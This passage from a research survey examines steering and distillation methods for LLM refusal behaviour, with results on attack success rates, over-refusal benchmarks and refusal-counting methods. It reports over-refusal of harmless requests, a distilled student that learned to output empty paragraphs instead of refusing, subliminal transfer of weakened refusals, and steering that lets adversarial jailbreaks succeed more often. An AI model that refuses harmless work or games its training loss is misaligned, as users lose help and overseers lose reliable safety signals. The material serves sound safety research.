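The loss was larger in Llama-3.2-3B when the program sampled tokens according to their probabilities. The model's average fell from 60.08 to 55.63, and its MATH score from 35.4 to 23.8. Its ASR fell only from 5.93% to 4.88%. The other three models lost between 0.16 and 0.85 points of general ability in this setting.

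### Testing the design choices

The choice of the 50 tokens was critical. In one experiment with Llama-3-8B, Li and colleagues selected them from the unsteered model's replies instead of the teacher's. The selected tokens were mostly formatting tokens such as line breaks, and the student learned to insert empty paragraphs instead of refusing. Its ASR on JailbreakBench rose from 1% to 75%. Because the student learns only what the loss measures, it can be unsafe even when the teacher's refusal is near-perfect.

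Li and colleagues also trained students on the whole vocabulary instead of the 50 tokens. In all four models, this lowered the average score on MATH and HumanEval, a programming test, by 0.4 to 3.9 points compared with SafeSteer-D. Forward KL also gave a lower average than reverse KL in all four. These comparisons measured only ability, so they don't show how the variants affected refusals.

Another variant rescaled the probabilities of the 50 safety tokens to add up to 1 before computing the loss. The student then has to match only their relative probabilities, not their total probability. This lowered the ASR further in three of the four models, to 0.21% in Qwen2.5-7B, but reduced ability in all four. In Llama-3.2-3B, the GSM8K score fell from 72.0% to 48.7%.

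Li and colleagues tried a simpler way to make a teacher, using a system prompt that told the model never to produce harmful content. Qwen2.5-7B had an average ASR of 4.46% with this prompt, compared with 0.00% when steered. They compared only the teachers, not students trained from them, so a prompted teacher might still train a good student. *EOPSA* (2026) uses prompted teachers, with one prompt for refusing harmful requests and another for answering harmless ones. This requires sorting the training prompts into harmful and harmless first, but it explicitly trains the student to answer harmless requests, which SafeSteer-D doesn't do.

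### Why the student didn't refuse everything

Li and colleagues gave all the models 805 harmless instructions from AlpacaEval and measured how many they refused:

| Model | Unmodified | Student | Steered teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.2% | 4.0% | 98.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.4% | 2.7% | 96.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.1% | 2.2% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.6% | 1.2% | 100.0% |

A language model judged the teacher's replies, while the other figures come from a search for stock refusal phrases. The Qwen students refused 54 instructions in total, compared with 29 for the unmodified models. This suggests a small but real increase, though the students did not come close to matching the teacher's behavior.

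The main reason is probably that the student was never trained to imitate the teacher on harmless requests. Every training prompt was harmful, so refusing was the right response. The teacher's refusals of harmless instructions were used only to find the 50 tokens. Chat models can already largely tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and light training can strengthen refusal where the model recognizes harm.

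This explanation is plausible but untested. The loss doesn't penalize the student for refusing harmless requests, and longer training could make these refusals more common. The restriction to 50 tokens may also have helped, but Li and colleagues didn't report how often the student trained on the full vocabulary refused harmless instructions. In their two-dimensional plot of final-layer activations on 300 harmless prompts, the student's points nearly coincide with the base model's, while the teacher's lie far away. However, the teacher's large shift would dominate such a plot and could hide smaller differences between the student and the base model.

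Using the teacher only to score text also keeps its own faulty output out of the training data. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for mathematics. When the researchers applied the teacher's steering throughout generation, one 8-billion-weight model's average score fell from 67.6% to 25.6%, but during distillation the steered model never writes a whole solution.

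Strauss and colleagues show that the form of the loss can also cause over-refusal. They distilled Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-1.7B without steering. When the loss compared whole replies, the student refused nearly all the harmless requests in the test, although its teacher refused only 17.5%. Losses that compared one token at a time did not cause this problem.

The difference arises because the whole-reply loss favors tokens after which the student and the teacher already agree. At each step, its gradient is the same as if the student were imitating an altered teacher:

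p_altered(v) ∝ p_teacher(v) · exp(−D(v))

Here D(v) is the divergence between the student's and the teacher's continuations after token v. Suppose the teacher assigns a probability of 90% to an answering token and 10% to a refusing token. A refusal is short and formulaic, so D might be 0.5 after the refusing token and 5 after the answering token. The altered teacher then assigns the refusing token a probability of 91%. This bias toward refusal is stronger when the student is small and the teacher is large, because the teacher's long answers are then especially hard to match. HCS distillation and SafeSteer-D avoid this effect because they compare one token at a time.

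### Traits that pass through harmless text

A student can also acquire a change in safety that its training text doesn't show. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, tested this in the same two models that Deng and colleagues used. They weakened the teachers' refusals by varying amounts and trained students of the same size on the teachers' replies to harmless prompts only. They then computed the share of the teacher's change that reached the student:

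τ = (ASR of student − ASR of control student) / (ASR of steered teacher − ASR of unsteered teacher)

The control student learned from the unsteered teacher's replies to the same prompts. The strongest steering raised the ASR of Qwen2.5's teacher from 4% to 92%. Its student had an ASR of 60%, compared with 6% for the control, so τ is 54/88, or 0.61. The LLaMA-2 students changed little until their teacher had almost completely stopped refusing, and their highest τ was 0.32.

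König and colleagues did not run a control with random steering directions, so any disturbance to the teacher might produce some of the effect. Still, the result means that inspecting training text for harmful content is not enough to rule out unsafe transfer from a steered teacher. They did not test whether extra caution also passes through harmless replies.

### Moving safety into a smaller network

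No published study appears to have distilled a safety-steered model into a smaller one. The smallest student of a safety-steered teacher discussed so far is Llama-3.2-3B, which was trained on a steered version of itself.

Blank and colleagues found that a steering vector taken from one model was much less useful for predicting text from another. The unintended transfer of traits also works mainly between copies of the same model. This is one reason to expect difficulty when the student and teacher are different models. It matters less for visible refusals, which any student can learn to imitate, but the student would learn the wording and probabilities of refusals and might not acquire the internal change that produced them.

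Distillation without steering shows what else can go wrong. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, trained smaller chat models to imitate larger ones on harmless instructions. The students had already had safety training, and the question was how much of it survived. The researchers formatted the training prompts either with the chat template or as plain text. They always tested with the chat template. These are the ASRs:

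| Teacher → student | Test set | Student before | After plain-text training | After chat-template training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B → 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 9B → 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen 7B → 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

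Training with the chat template made every student less safe. It also changed the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts inside the model. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between the old and new directions was 0.53 after chat-template training and 0.99 after plain-text training. The plain-text students were safer but improved less at following instructions.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the same harmless data, also with the chat template, raised Gemma's ASR on SORRY-Bench to 53.2%, about as much as distillation did, so distillation itself may not be the cause of the increase. If a developer distils steering into a model and then compresses that model using everyday data, the compression could therefore remove some of the added safety.

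Copying refusals from an unrelated, stronger model is not a reliable alternative. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) fine-tuned three open models, including Gemma-2-2B, on OpenAI's o1-mini's refusals to about 28,000 adversarial prompts, and this made safety worse. *EASE* (2025) distilled reasoning about safety rules into small models and found that smaller reasoning models were better teachers for Qwen2.5-1.5B than larger ones. The researchers think the small student could not follow the more complex reasoning of a powerful teacher.

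A small model can also generate its own training data. *ThinkSafe* (2026) instructs a model to refuse harmful requests and then trains it on its replies, with models as small as Qwen3-0.6B. Because the data come from the model itself, its reasoning ability remained largely intact, whereas data from a different model family consistently reduced it. Li and colleagues similarly steer a 3-billion-weight model and use it as its own teacher. For a developer who needs a small model, current evidence supports steering that model directly more than steering a large one and compressing the result, although the gain in Llama-3.2-3B was only 1.2 points.

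## Over-refusal and how it is measured

The steered teacher behind SafeSteer-D refused nearly every harmless request, which is obvious from its replies. Milder over-refusal is harder to measure because researchers must decide which requests are harmless and which replies count as refusals.

A model over-refuses when it declines a request that it could have answered in full without contributing to harm. The usual measure is a simple proportion:

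over-refusal rate = harmless prompts refused / harmless prompts tested

Some papers report the compliance rate instead, which is the share of prompts answered. The two rates add up to 100% only if every reply is either a refusal or an answer, and many replies are neither. XSTest, a set of prompts for testing over-refusal, includes the question "How can I annihilate the bed bugs in my house?" These invented replies show the main possibilities:

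| Reply | Type | Over-refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with killing living things." | Refusal | Yes |
| "Bed bugs are a common problem. You could ask a professional." | Evasive partial answer | Not strictly, but the user still lacks an answer |
| Full instructions, then a paragraph on the ethics of killing insects | Needless warning | No |
| "Bed bed bed bed bed" | Incoherent output | No, though it is useless |

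A correct refusal and an over-refusal can use exactly the same words, so identifying over-refusal requires looking at the request as well as the reply.

### Where the definition becomes difficult

A question about "annihilating" bed bugs is plainly harmless despite the wording, but it can still be hard to tell whether a model has refused to answer it. In an example from *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, a model said that as an AI it couldn't give specific pest control advice, then offered general information and resources. Three human annotators disagreed about whether this was a refusal.

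Over-refusal is hard to judge when a question is dual-use, because only part of the answer may be harmless. Suppose someone asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. A model that refuses to name the combinations to avoid is over-refusing, since that information prevents accidents. But it would be correct to decline to explain how to produce a dangerous quantity of gas. A good reply might therefore answer one part and refuse another, which a single label can't record.

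Other requests are harmful only in some contexts. One prompt in the same paper reads, "There must be a way to do this without getting punished. Any suggestions?" The unsteered Gemma model asked what "this" referred to. After steering, it said it couldn't make suggestions for harmful or unethical acts. Neither reply answers the question, but asking for the missing context is reasonable, whereas refusing assumes bad intent. A measure that only records whether the model answered would score both replies the same.

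### Why ordinary instructions are a weak test

Lee and colleagues tested their gated steering method on Alpaca instructions, and Li and colleagues tested SafeSteer-D on AlpacaEval. Most of these instructions ask for things like recipes, summaries or letters, and few contain anything alarming, so a model that refused every question containing the word "kill" could do very well.

*ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can refuse many more harmless questions while its AlpacaEval score barely changes. One of the methods it tests, SafeSwitch, uses a small classifier on the model's internal states to decide when to steer toward refusal. On AlpacaEval, SafeSwitch had a win rate of 48.0% with Llama-3.1-8B and 48.5% with Qwen2.5-7B, where 50% would mean no change from the unmodified model. But the share of harmless XSTest questions answered fell from 93.6% to 78.8% with Llama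 and from 96.8% to 74.4% with Qwen. If SafeSwitch had also made the models refuse a fifth of the AlpacaEval instructions and lose those comparisons, their win rates would have dropped by about ten points.

Ordinary instructions are still worth testing because they are closer to what most users ask, but they can't show whether a model mistakes harmless requests for harmful ones that look similar.

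### XSTest and OR-Bench

XSTest, published in 2023, contains 250 harmless prompts designed to resemble unsafe requests, for example by using violent words with an innocent meaning. It also includes 200 unsafe prompts for contrast, because a model could avoid over-refusal completely by answering everything.

OR-Bench, from 2024, is much larger, with about 80,000 prompts. Language models turned harmful requests into harmless ones that still look suspicious, and other models filtered out any that remained harmful. A harder subset contains roughly 1,000 prompts that even strong models of the time often refused. Automatic generation gives wider coverage than writing by hand, but some labels may be wrong because the filtering models can make mistakes.

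Scores on these tests mean little without results on harmful prompts. In *Mitigating Over-Refusal in Aligned Large Language Models via Inference-Time Activation Energy*, Jiang, Ou and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen3-1.7B answered 95.5% of a sample of hard OR-Bench prompts, but also 61.5% of the harmful prompts from HarmBench. Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 14.8% and 1.6%, respectively. Qwen therefore scored higher on OR-Bench partly because it refused less often in general, including when it should have refused.

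XSTest is also too small to detect minor changes. If a model answers 93.6% of the 250 harmless prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 90% to 96%. Many current models score in the nineties, which leaves little room to measure improvement. The prompts have been public since 2023, so developers may have trained on them or on similar examples.

Results from different papers may not be comparable even for the same model. Sheng and colleagues report that the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B answered 92.4% of the harmless XSTest questions, and Kwon and colleagues report 93.6%. Jiang and colleagues give 85.2% in one comparison and 94.0% in another. Differences this large exceed many of the effects that steering papers report, so only comparisons within a single experiment are reliable.

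### Phrase matching compared with model judges

Phrase matching, the least resource-intensive way to count refusals, searches each reply for expressions such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". It misses refusals that are worded differently and can wrongly flag a helpful answer that contains one of these phrases.

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured these errors on 160 outputs from a study of refusal steering. They compared phrase matching with an independent judge, which they don't identify. The judge found 80 refusals. Phrase matching caught 46 of them and also flagged one of the 80 other outputs. Its precision, the share of flagged outputs that were refusals, was 46/47, or 97.9%. Its recall, the share of refusals that it caught, was 46/80, or 57.5%. Many of the refusals it missed were soft ones, which declined without a stock phrase, for instance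 by objecting that the request perpetuated a stereotype.

Precision is high partly because half of the outputs in the sample were refusals. Refusals should be much rarer on harmless prompts. If only 5% of outputs were refusals and the error rates stayed the same, precision would fall to about 71%. This estimate is rough because it depends on a single false positive.

Low recall is especially misleading when steering changes the wording of refusals. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 harmless requests. With the error rates above, phrase matching would count about 12 or 13 refusals. If steering then softened the wording and recall dropped to 30%, the count would fall to about 7. Over-refusal would seem to have fallen by almost half, although the model still refused the same 20 requests.

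Stronger steering made phrase matching less reliable. Phrase matching agreed with the judge on 78.1% of outputs overall, but on only 60% at a steering strength of 10 and 50% at a strength of 20. Khan and colleagues attribute the decline to outputs that collapsed into repetition. But they chose equal numbers of refusals and non-refusals at each strength, so the judge must have counted half the outputs as refusals even at the highest strength. Some of these may have been readable refusals in unusual words, or the judge may have labelled broken text as refusal. Labelling every output a non-refusal would also have given 50% agreement at that strength.

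Khan and colleagues used three automatic rules to remove incoherent outputs from their main analysis. The rules excluded any output that had fewer than five tokens, repeated one token more than 15 times in a row, or was extremely improbable under the unsteered model. Without such a filter, phrase matching counts most broken text as compliance. However, the length rule could also discard a very short refusal such as "I cannot."

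A model judge reads the whole reply instead of searching for phrases. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares phrase matching with one such judge, WildGuard, on replies to all 450 XSTest prompts. Three of the paper's authors also labelled the replies, and all three agreed on 401. WildGuard gave the same label as the humans on 96.3% of those 401 replies, and phrase matching did so on 90.0%.

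WildGuard's agreement with the majority human label fell to 89.5% when the researchers included the disputed replies. In their examples, WildGuard labelled replies as refusals when they asked for clarification, corrected a false premise or gave a partial answer. It may therefore overstate over-refusal in cases where phrase matching would understate it. The comparison also used ordinary replies, so WildGuard might be less accurate on the unusual text that strong steering can produce.

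### How over-refusal grows with steering strength

WildGuard supplied the refusal counts for the eleven refusal directions in the same paper. The test used 100 prompts that Gemma-2-9B should refuse and 100 harmless ones. Each range in this table covers all eleven directions:

| Steering strength | Prompts correctly refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89–97% | 20–29% |
| 30 | 91–99% | 38–82% |
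| 60 | 94–100% | 47–100% |
| 100 | 98–100% | 88–100% |

The weakest setting produced most of the useful effect. For the main safety direction, increasing the strength from 10 to 30 raised correct refusals only from 95% to 97%, but it raised refusals of harmless prompts from 25% to 59%.

The researchers say they chose the smallest strength that made the model refuse at least 90% of the target prompts while keeping refusals of harmless prompts under a limit, which they don't state. At a strength of 10, ten of the eleven directions met the 90% target, and the other reached 89%. But the paper's main results for Gemma use a strength of 100, which makes adding a refusal direction look less selective than it can be with careful tuning.

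It is unclear how much over-refusal the weakest setting added. The paper says that the unsteered model refused half of the harmless prompts, because the researchers selected 50 that it had refused and 50 that it had answered. If that rate held during the test, pushing Gemma toward refusal cut its over-refusal from 50% to between 20% and 29%, which would be very strange, so the unsteered rate was probably lower than 50%. For Llama, the paper's figures at zero strength are 44% for the target prompts and 26% for the harmless ones. The table can therefore be used to compare the strengths with one another, but not to compare the weakest one with no steering.

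Deng and colleagues report no over-refusal benchmark for Head Competition Steering (HCS), so it has no such curve. Their head-scaling test does report false alarms, but the models in it were classifying requests, not answering them. Running the 250 harmless XSTest prompts at each of the five values of α in their results would take only 1,250 replies per model.

Another finding suggests that the trade-off may be avoidable. The researchers computed a direction that separates harmless prompts the model wrongly refuses from those it correctly answers. Its cosine similarity with the main refusal direction averaged only about 0.10, although it was 0.39 when they built the main direction from XSTest prompts. If over-refusal has a partly separate direction inside the model, a method could reduce it without weakening refusal of harmful requests as much.

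### Steering away from over-refusal

SCANS, a method from 2024, was an early attempt to do this. It extracts a refusal vector, uses the model's activations to judge whether a request is harmful, and steers toward or away from refusal accordingly. Jiang and colleagues object that such methods depend on manually written pairs of prompts, such as a question about killing a person and one about killing a Python process (a running computer program). They also argue that a single vector can't suit every input.

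Their own method, Energy Landscape Steering (ELS), uses a small separate network to compute an energy E(h) for each activation h. Low energy should indicate an appropriate reply, and high energy an inappropriate one. To train the network, Jiang and colleagues collected the model's replies to 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful prompts. They counted answers to harmless prompts and refusals of harmful ones as good, and the opposite cases as bad. The training loss for a good activation with energy E₊, compared with bad ones with energies E₋, is

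L = −ln[exp(−E₊/τ) / (exp(−E₊/τ) + Σ exp(−E₋/τ))]

The sum covers the bad activations, and τ is 0.1. With a single bad activation, the loss is 0.69 if the two energies are equal and falls to 0.13 if the bad activation's energy is 0.2 higher. Training therefore pushes the energies of the two kinds of activation apart.

While the model writes, the program moves the activation in the direction that lowers the energy fastest:

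h′ = h − η∇E(h)

For Llama-3.1-8B, η is 0.1 and the program repeats this step three times per token in each of 15 layers. Jiang and colleagues say the update hardly affects activations that already have low energy. The loss doesn't ensure this, because it depends on the level of the energy, while the size of the update depends on the slope of the energy.

Jiang and colleagues published the method at ACL, a conference on computational linguistics, in July 2026. These are some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B. All three columns give the share of prompts that they counted as answered:

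| Method | Harmful HarmBench prompts | Hard OR-Bench prompts | Harmless XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 10.7% | 57.3% | 85.2% |
| Safety system prompt | 2.3% | 41.0% | 37.6% |
| Removing a false-refusal direction | 14.6% | 76.6% | 93.9% |
| CAST | 10.9% | 70.3% | 91.2% |
| AlphaSteer | 11.1% | 77.3% | 96.0% |
| ELS | 9.4% | 82.6% | 97.6% |

The older Llama-2-7B-Chat improved even more, from 14.8% to 78.4% on OR-Bench, while its rate on HarmBench rose only from 1.6% to 2.5%. The choice of training prompts does not seem critical, since Llama-3.1 scored 82.6% on OR-Bench with prompts from a medical safety dataset and 83.7% with more general ones.

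Jiang and colleagues used phrase matching both to label the training replies and to produce the scores in the table. The network learned to avoid activations that come before a refusal phrase on a harmless prompt, and the test counted refusal phrases. On their sample of 264 OR-Bench prompts, ELS produced about 67 more replies without such a phrase. Some of these replies may be full answers, and others may be soft refusals or evasive partial answers.

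ELS probably does not simply suppress refusal phrases everywhere, because the rate on HarmBench should then have risen sharply. It evidently affects replies to harmful and harmless prompts differently, so some real gain in helpfulness is plausible. To measure this gain, a model judge or human readers would have to examine the replies to harmless prompts.

The figures for CAST and AlphaSteer are another reason for caution. As originally published, both methods push a model toward refusal, but in the tests by Jiang and colleagues they made Llama-3.1 answer more harmless prompts. Kwon and colleagues found that CAST lowered the same model's XSTest rate from 93.6% to 87.6%. Jiang and colleagues may have set up the methods differently, or steering may have replaced standard refusal phrases with other wording.

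### Making refusals more useful

Another approach changes what the user receives when the model recognizes a harmful request. SafeSteer-V, the 2025 SafeSteer method of Ghosh and colleagues, steers toward safe content with a separate vector for each category of harm and is not meant to force a refusal. For example, a reply about a dangerous activity could discuss its risks.

Kwon and colleagues tested SafeSteer-V with Llama-3.1-8B on four sets of harmful prompts, using GPT-4o to judge the replies. The model still refused about as often as before, and many of its refusals were short and formulaic. The share of replies offering an alternative rose from 24.5% to 32.0%, but about three quarters of the increase came from MaliciousInstruct, where the share rose from 16% to 92%. On the other three sets, it rose by about two points. The three published scores for SafeSteer-V on MaliciousInstruct are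 identical to those for ALTSTEER, the researchers' own method, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. They didn't test SafeSteer-V on harmless prompts, so their results don't show whether it reduces over-refusal.

ALTSTEER combines refusal with a constructive alternative. Its gate measures how closely the prompt's activations align with a refusal direction, averaged over all L layers:

s(x) = (1/L) · Σ cos(h_l(x), r_l)

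Here h_l is the activation at the last prompt token in layer l. Kwon and colleagues compute r_l by taking the average activation for harmful prompts that the model refuses and subtracting the average for harmful prompts that it answers. Since both groups consist of harmful prompts, the difference should reflect refusal more than the subject of the prompt. The program steers only if s is above zero.

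The figures for this gate imply that it turned steering on for about 2% of harmless prompts in Llama-3.1 and under 1% in Qwen2.5. It missed 23.5% of harmful prompts in Llama and 19.4% in Qwen, and the models handled those without steering.

When the gate fires, ALTSTEER adds both the refusal vector and an alternative vector. The alternative vector is the difference between refusals that explain themselves and suggest something safe and refusals that do neither, with any part along the refusal direction removed. The strengths of the two vectors change at each token i:

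λ_ref(i) = λ_ref(0) · (1 − √(i/T))

λ_alt(i) = λ_alt(0) · (1 + √(i/T))

T is the maximum reply length of 512 tokens. For Llama, the refusal strength starts at 1.5 and the alternative strength at 1.0. By token 128, a quarter of T, the refusal strength has fallen to 0.75 and the alternative strength has risen to 1.5. The reply therefore tends to begin with a refusal and move on to an explanation or a safer suggestion.

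With ALTSTEER, Llama still answered 93.6% of harmless XSTest prompts, while Qwen's share fell from 96.8% to 95.2%, a difference of four prompts. ALTSTEER therefore avoids most of the over-refusal that other steering methods cause, but it doesn't reduce the over-refusal already present in the model. When the gate fires on a harmless prompt, the refusal might be less of a problem for the user, because it would come with an alternative. Kwon and colleagues didn't examine these replies.

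The clear gain was in Llama's replies to harmful requests, where the share offering an alternative rose from 24.5% to 74.6% and the share offering a safe alternative rose from 22.4% to 61.1%. This is better evidence of helpfulness than a fall in refusal phrases, because GPT-4o checked whether the replies contained alternatives. Qwen already offered alternatives in most cases, and its share of replies with a safe alternative fell slightly, from 84.3% to 83.1%.

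Longer and more helpful replies also gave Llama more opportunity to include harmful information. Without steering, 8.6% of the alternatives it offered were unsafe, compared with 18.0% with ALTSTEER. Unsafe alternatives rose from about 2% to 13% as a share of all harmful prompts.

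## Unintended effects on ability and on resistance to attack

Llama's unsafe alternatives under ALTSTEER were a side effect within the very replies that the method set out to improve. Steering can also change things that nobody set out to change, such as a model's knowledge or its resistance to attack. Specificity is the degree to which an intervention changes only its target. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, divide it into three kinds. They apply the scheme to steering that reduces over-refusal, and it extends naturally to steering that increases refusal:

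| Kind of specificity | What should stay the same | When the aim is less over-refusal | When the aim is more refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Fluency and unrelated abilities | Scores for knowledge and mathematics | Scores for knowledge and mathematics |
| Control | Closely related behavior | The model still refuses harmful requests | The model still answers harmless requests |
| Robust | That related behavior under changed or adversarial conditions | It still refuses harmful requests in adversarial form | It still answers harmless requests in unusual form |

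Goyal and Daumé reviewed twelve earlier methods and benchmarks. Eight tested general specificity, two tested control specificity (one only in part), and none tested robust specificity.

### What Head Competition Steering does to general ability

Deng and colleagues tested Head Competition Steering (HCS) for general specificity only. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and IFEval, which gives a model instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. These are the scores in percent:

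| Model | LLaMA-2, MMLU | LLaMA-2, IFEval | Qwen2.5, MMLU | Qwen2.5, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 47.1 | 31.6 | 74.1 | 72.5 |
| HCS with random heads | 47.1 | 28.8 | 74.0 | 65.1 |
| HCS | 48.1 | 29.8 | 71.8 | 61.6 |
| Distilled student | 47.7 | 31.4 | 74.1 | 71.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 44.2 | 26.3 | 70.6 | 59.2 |

HCS lowered Qwen's scores by 2.3 points on MMLU and 10.9 on IFEval. The IFEval score may have fallen further because HCS corrects every token, and an IFEval reply can run to hundreds of tokens while an MMLU answer can be a single letter. If each correction had a 0.1% chance of spoiling the reply, HCS would spoil about a quarter of 300-token replies but almost no one-letter answers.

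Using random heads instead of the selected ones lowered Qwen's IFEval score by 7.4 points, about two thirds of the loss under HCS. In LLaMA, random heads lowered the score more than the selected heads (2.8 points versus 1.8). Most of the damage to instruction following therefore seems to come from the procedure itself rather than from the selected heads' role in safety. The remaining 3.5 points in Qwen could be due to chance, since IFEval has only about 540 prompts.

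The MMLU loss has a different pattern. Steering random heads lowered Qwen's score by 0.1 points, while steering the selected heads lowered it by 2.3. That difference is too large to be chance if Deng and colleagues used all of the roughly 14,000 questions. The selected heads may also help the model answer knowledge questions, or the steered model may have refused some questions on subjects such as medicine or computer security.

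### How an average can obscure a loss

Deng and colleagues also combine safety and ability in one overall score:

Overall = [(100 − ASR₁) + (100 − ASR₂) + MMLU + IFEval] / 4

ASR₁ and ASR₂ are the attack success rates on the two test sets. HCS raised Qwen's score on this measure from 60.7 to 79.4. Lower attack success rates added 22.0 points, while losses on MMLU and IFEval subtracted 0.6 and 2.7 points. Even if Qwen with HCS had failed every IFEval instruction, it would have scored 64.0, still above the unmodified model.

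The overall score is even more lenient for LLaMA. A model that refused every request would have an ASR of 0% on both sets and so would score at least 50, while the unmodified LLaMA scores 48.7. Because the overall score can be higher for a useless model than for a working one, the separate scores are a much better guide to the unintended effects of HCS.

### Why the student recovered

In Qwen, the distilled student lost only 0.6 points on IFEval and none on MMLU. This fits Deng and colleagues' suggestion that training smooths out the instabilities of steering.

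A simpler explanation is that the student was never trained to copy the teacher's distorted replies to harmless prompts. HCS steers every request, so it also distorts replies to IFEval instructions, but the student trained only on the teacher's replies to 520 harmful prompts. The SafeSteer-D students also trained only on harmful prompts, and they too kept most of their ability.

Light training alone doesn't protect ability. Ordinary fine-tuning with the same LoRA settings, learning rate and number of passes lowered Qwen's IFEval score by 13.3 points. The text used for this fine-tuning may account for part of the difference, but Deng and colleagues don't describe it.

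Fine-tuning also pushes the probability of each token in the training text toward 100%, while distillation pushes it only toward the teacher's probability. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the student gives the one in the training text 60% while the teacher gives it 70%. The gradient on that token's logit is 0.40 in size under fine-tuning but only about 0.11 under the distillation loss, and the distillation gradient falls to zero once the student reaches 70%. Distillation therefore changes the weights little where the teacher and the original model nearly agree.

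Researchers could help decide between these explanations by training a second student on HCS replies to harmless instructions as well. If its IFEval score stayed near 72, training would be smoothing out the damage. If the score fell toward 62, the first student probably avoided the damage because its training included no harmless requests.

### Comparing methods at equal strength or equal effect

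The test with random heads used the same procedure but may not have disturbed the model equally. If random heads have smaller outputs than the selected ones, tripling them changes the residual stream less, and a method that changes very little can look harmless for that reason alone.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, published in July, describe two ways to make comparisons fairer. Researchers can choose settings at which the methods have the same effect on behavior, then compare what each one costs. They can also choose settings at which the methods change the activations by the same relative amount:

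perturbation = |h′ − h| / |h|

If an activation has length 100 and steering moves it by 24, the perturbation is 0.24. The two comparisons can give different answers, as an experiment with Gemma-2-9B shows. Luo and colleagues raised refusal in two ways, by adding a refusal direction and by amplifying refusal features from a sparse autoencoder. They measured the share of harmful prompts that the model answered and its score on the mathematics test GSM8K:

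| Perturbation | Harmful prompts answered, direction | Harmful prompts answered, features | GSM8K, direction | GSM8K, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unmodified) | 90.8% | 90.8% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 0.24 | 36.3% | 17.3% | 67.1% | 51.3% |
| 0.30 | 29.1% | 11.7% | 67.5% | 39.8% |
| 0.42 | 18.1% | 5.2% | 67.7% | 13.5% |
| 0.47 | 14.2% | 0.4% | 67.7% | 4.1% |

At a perturbation of 0.24, amplifying the features looks much safer than adding the direction. But adding the direction at 0.42 achieves nearly the same safety as amplifying the features at 0.24 (18.1% versus 17.3%), with a higher GSM8K score (67.7% versus 51.3%). Amplifying the features therefore lowered the score more for a similar safety benefit, even though it changed the activations less. The lower score may include refusals of mathematics problems as well as wrong answers, though either would be a loss for the user.

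Luo and colleagues compare the two methods at a target of at most 30% of harmful prompts answered. They report that the direction needs a perturbation of about 0.30 and loses 3 points on GSM8K, while the features need about 0.24 and lose 19 points. This slightly overstates the features' disadvantage, because at 0.24 they had already brought the share of harmful prompts answered well below 30%. The comparison at 17–18% of harmful prompts answered avoids this problem and still favors the direction.

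Comparing methods at equal total perturbation can also mislead if they act at different layers. In tests of interventions that weaken refusal, Luo and colleagues first found features 7 to 10 percentage points more effective than a direction at equal perturbation, but they had applied the direction at all layers and the features at only one. When they applied both at the same layer, the features were 3 to 29 points less effective. They don't state whether the direction in the experiment on raising refusal acted at one layer or all of them, so the ranking in that experiment might also depend on the layers.

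In Gemma-2-2B, the smallest model tested, one judge counted 47.7% of the replies under a strong feature intervention as harmful, while a second judge, which checks whether a reply actually carries out the harmful request, counted 0.8%. The two judges agreed much more closely on the larger models. Researchers who develop a steering method on a very small model with a single judge could mistake broken text for harmful replies.

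HCS and its alternatives should also be compared at similar levels of safety. Ordinary fine-tuning made LLaMA about as safe as HCS did, so the lower ability scores after fine-tuning are a real disadvantage. In Qwen, fine-tuning was worse than HCS on both safety and ability.

### Less over-refusal, weaker resistance to attack

Goyal and Daumé tested robust specificity with steering that reduces over-refusal, the reverse of what HCS does. They applied five steering methods to four chat models with 2 to 8 billion weights. For each method, they used 256 examples for training and 100 more to choose the settings that gave the largest gap between how often the model answered harmless prompts that seem harmful and how often it answered truly harmful ones. In the main experiment, the training data also included refusals of harmful requests, to preserve this behavior. They then tested the steered models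 on 100 harmful requests and 2,500 adversarial versions of them.

These are the results for the simplest method, which adds the difference between two average activations. PHTest is a set of harmless prompts that models often refuse:

| Model | PHTest prompts answered | MMLU | Safe replies, direct harmful requests | Safe replies, adversarial versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% → 92% | 55% → 48% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
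| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% → 94% | 62% → 59% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% → 100% | 49% → 50% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63% → 81% | 29% → 29% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

Steering mostly preserved the models' general abilities. The larger Llama lost 7 points on MMLU, which Goyal and Daumé don't count as significant, although with 500 questions the loss is about two standard errors. In most cases, safety scores for direct requests changed by only a few points.

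Under adversarial prompting, all five methods made all four models less safe. The share of safe replies fell by 19 to 30 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, 5 to 18 in Qwen, 8 to 15 in Llama-3.2-3B and 10 to 16 in Gemma. In Qwen, the method with the smallest loss had barely reduced over-refusal. The paper's text reports these falls in relative terms, so a fall of 30 points from 55% appears as a 55% drop.

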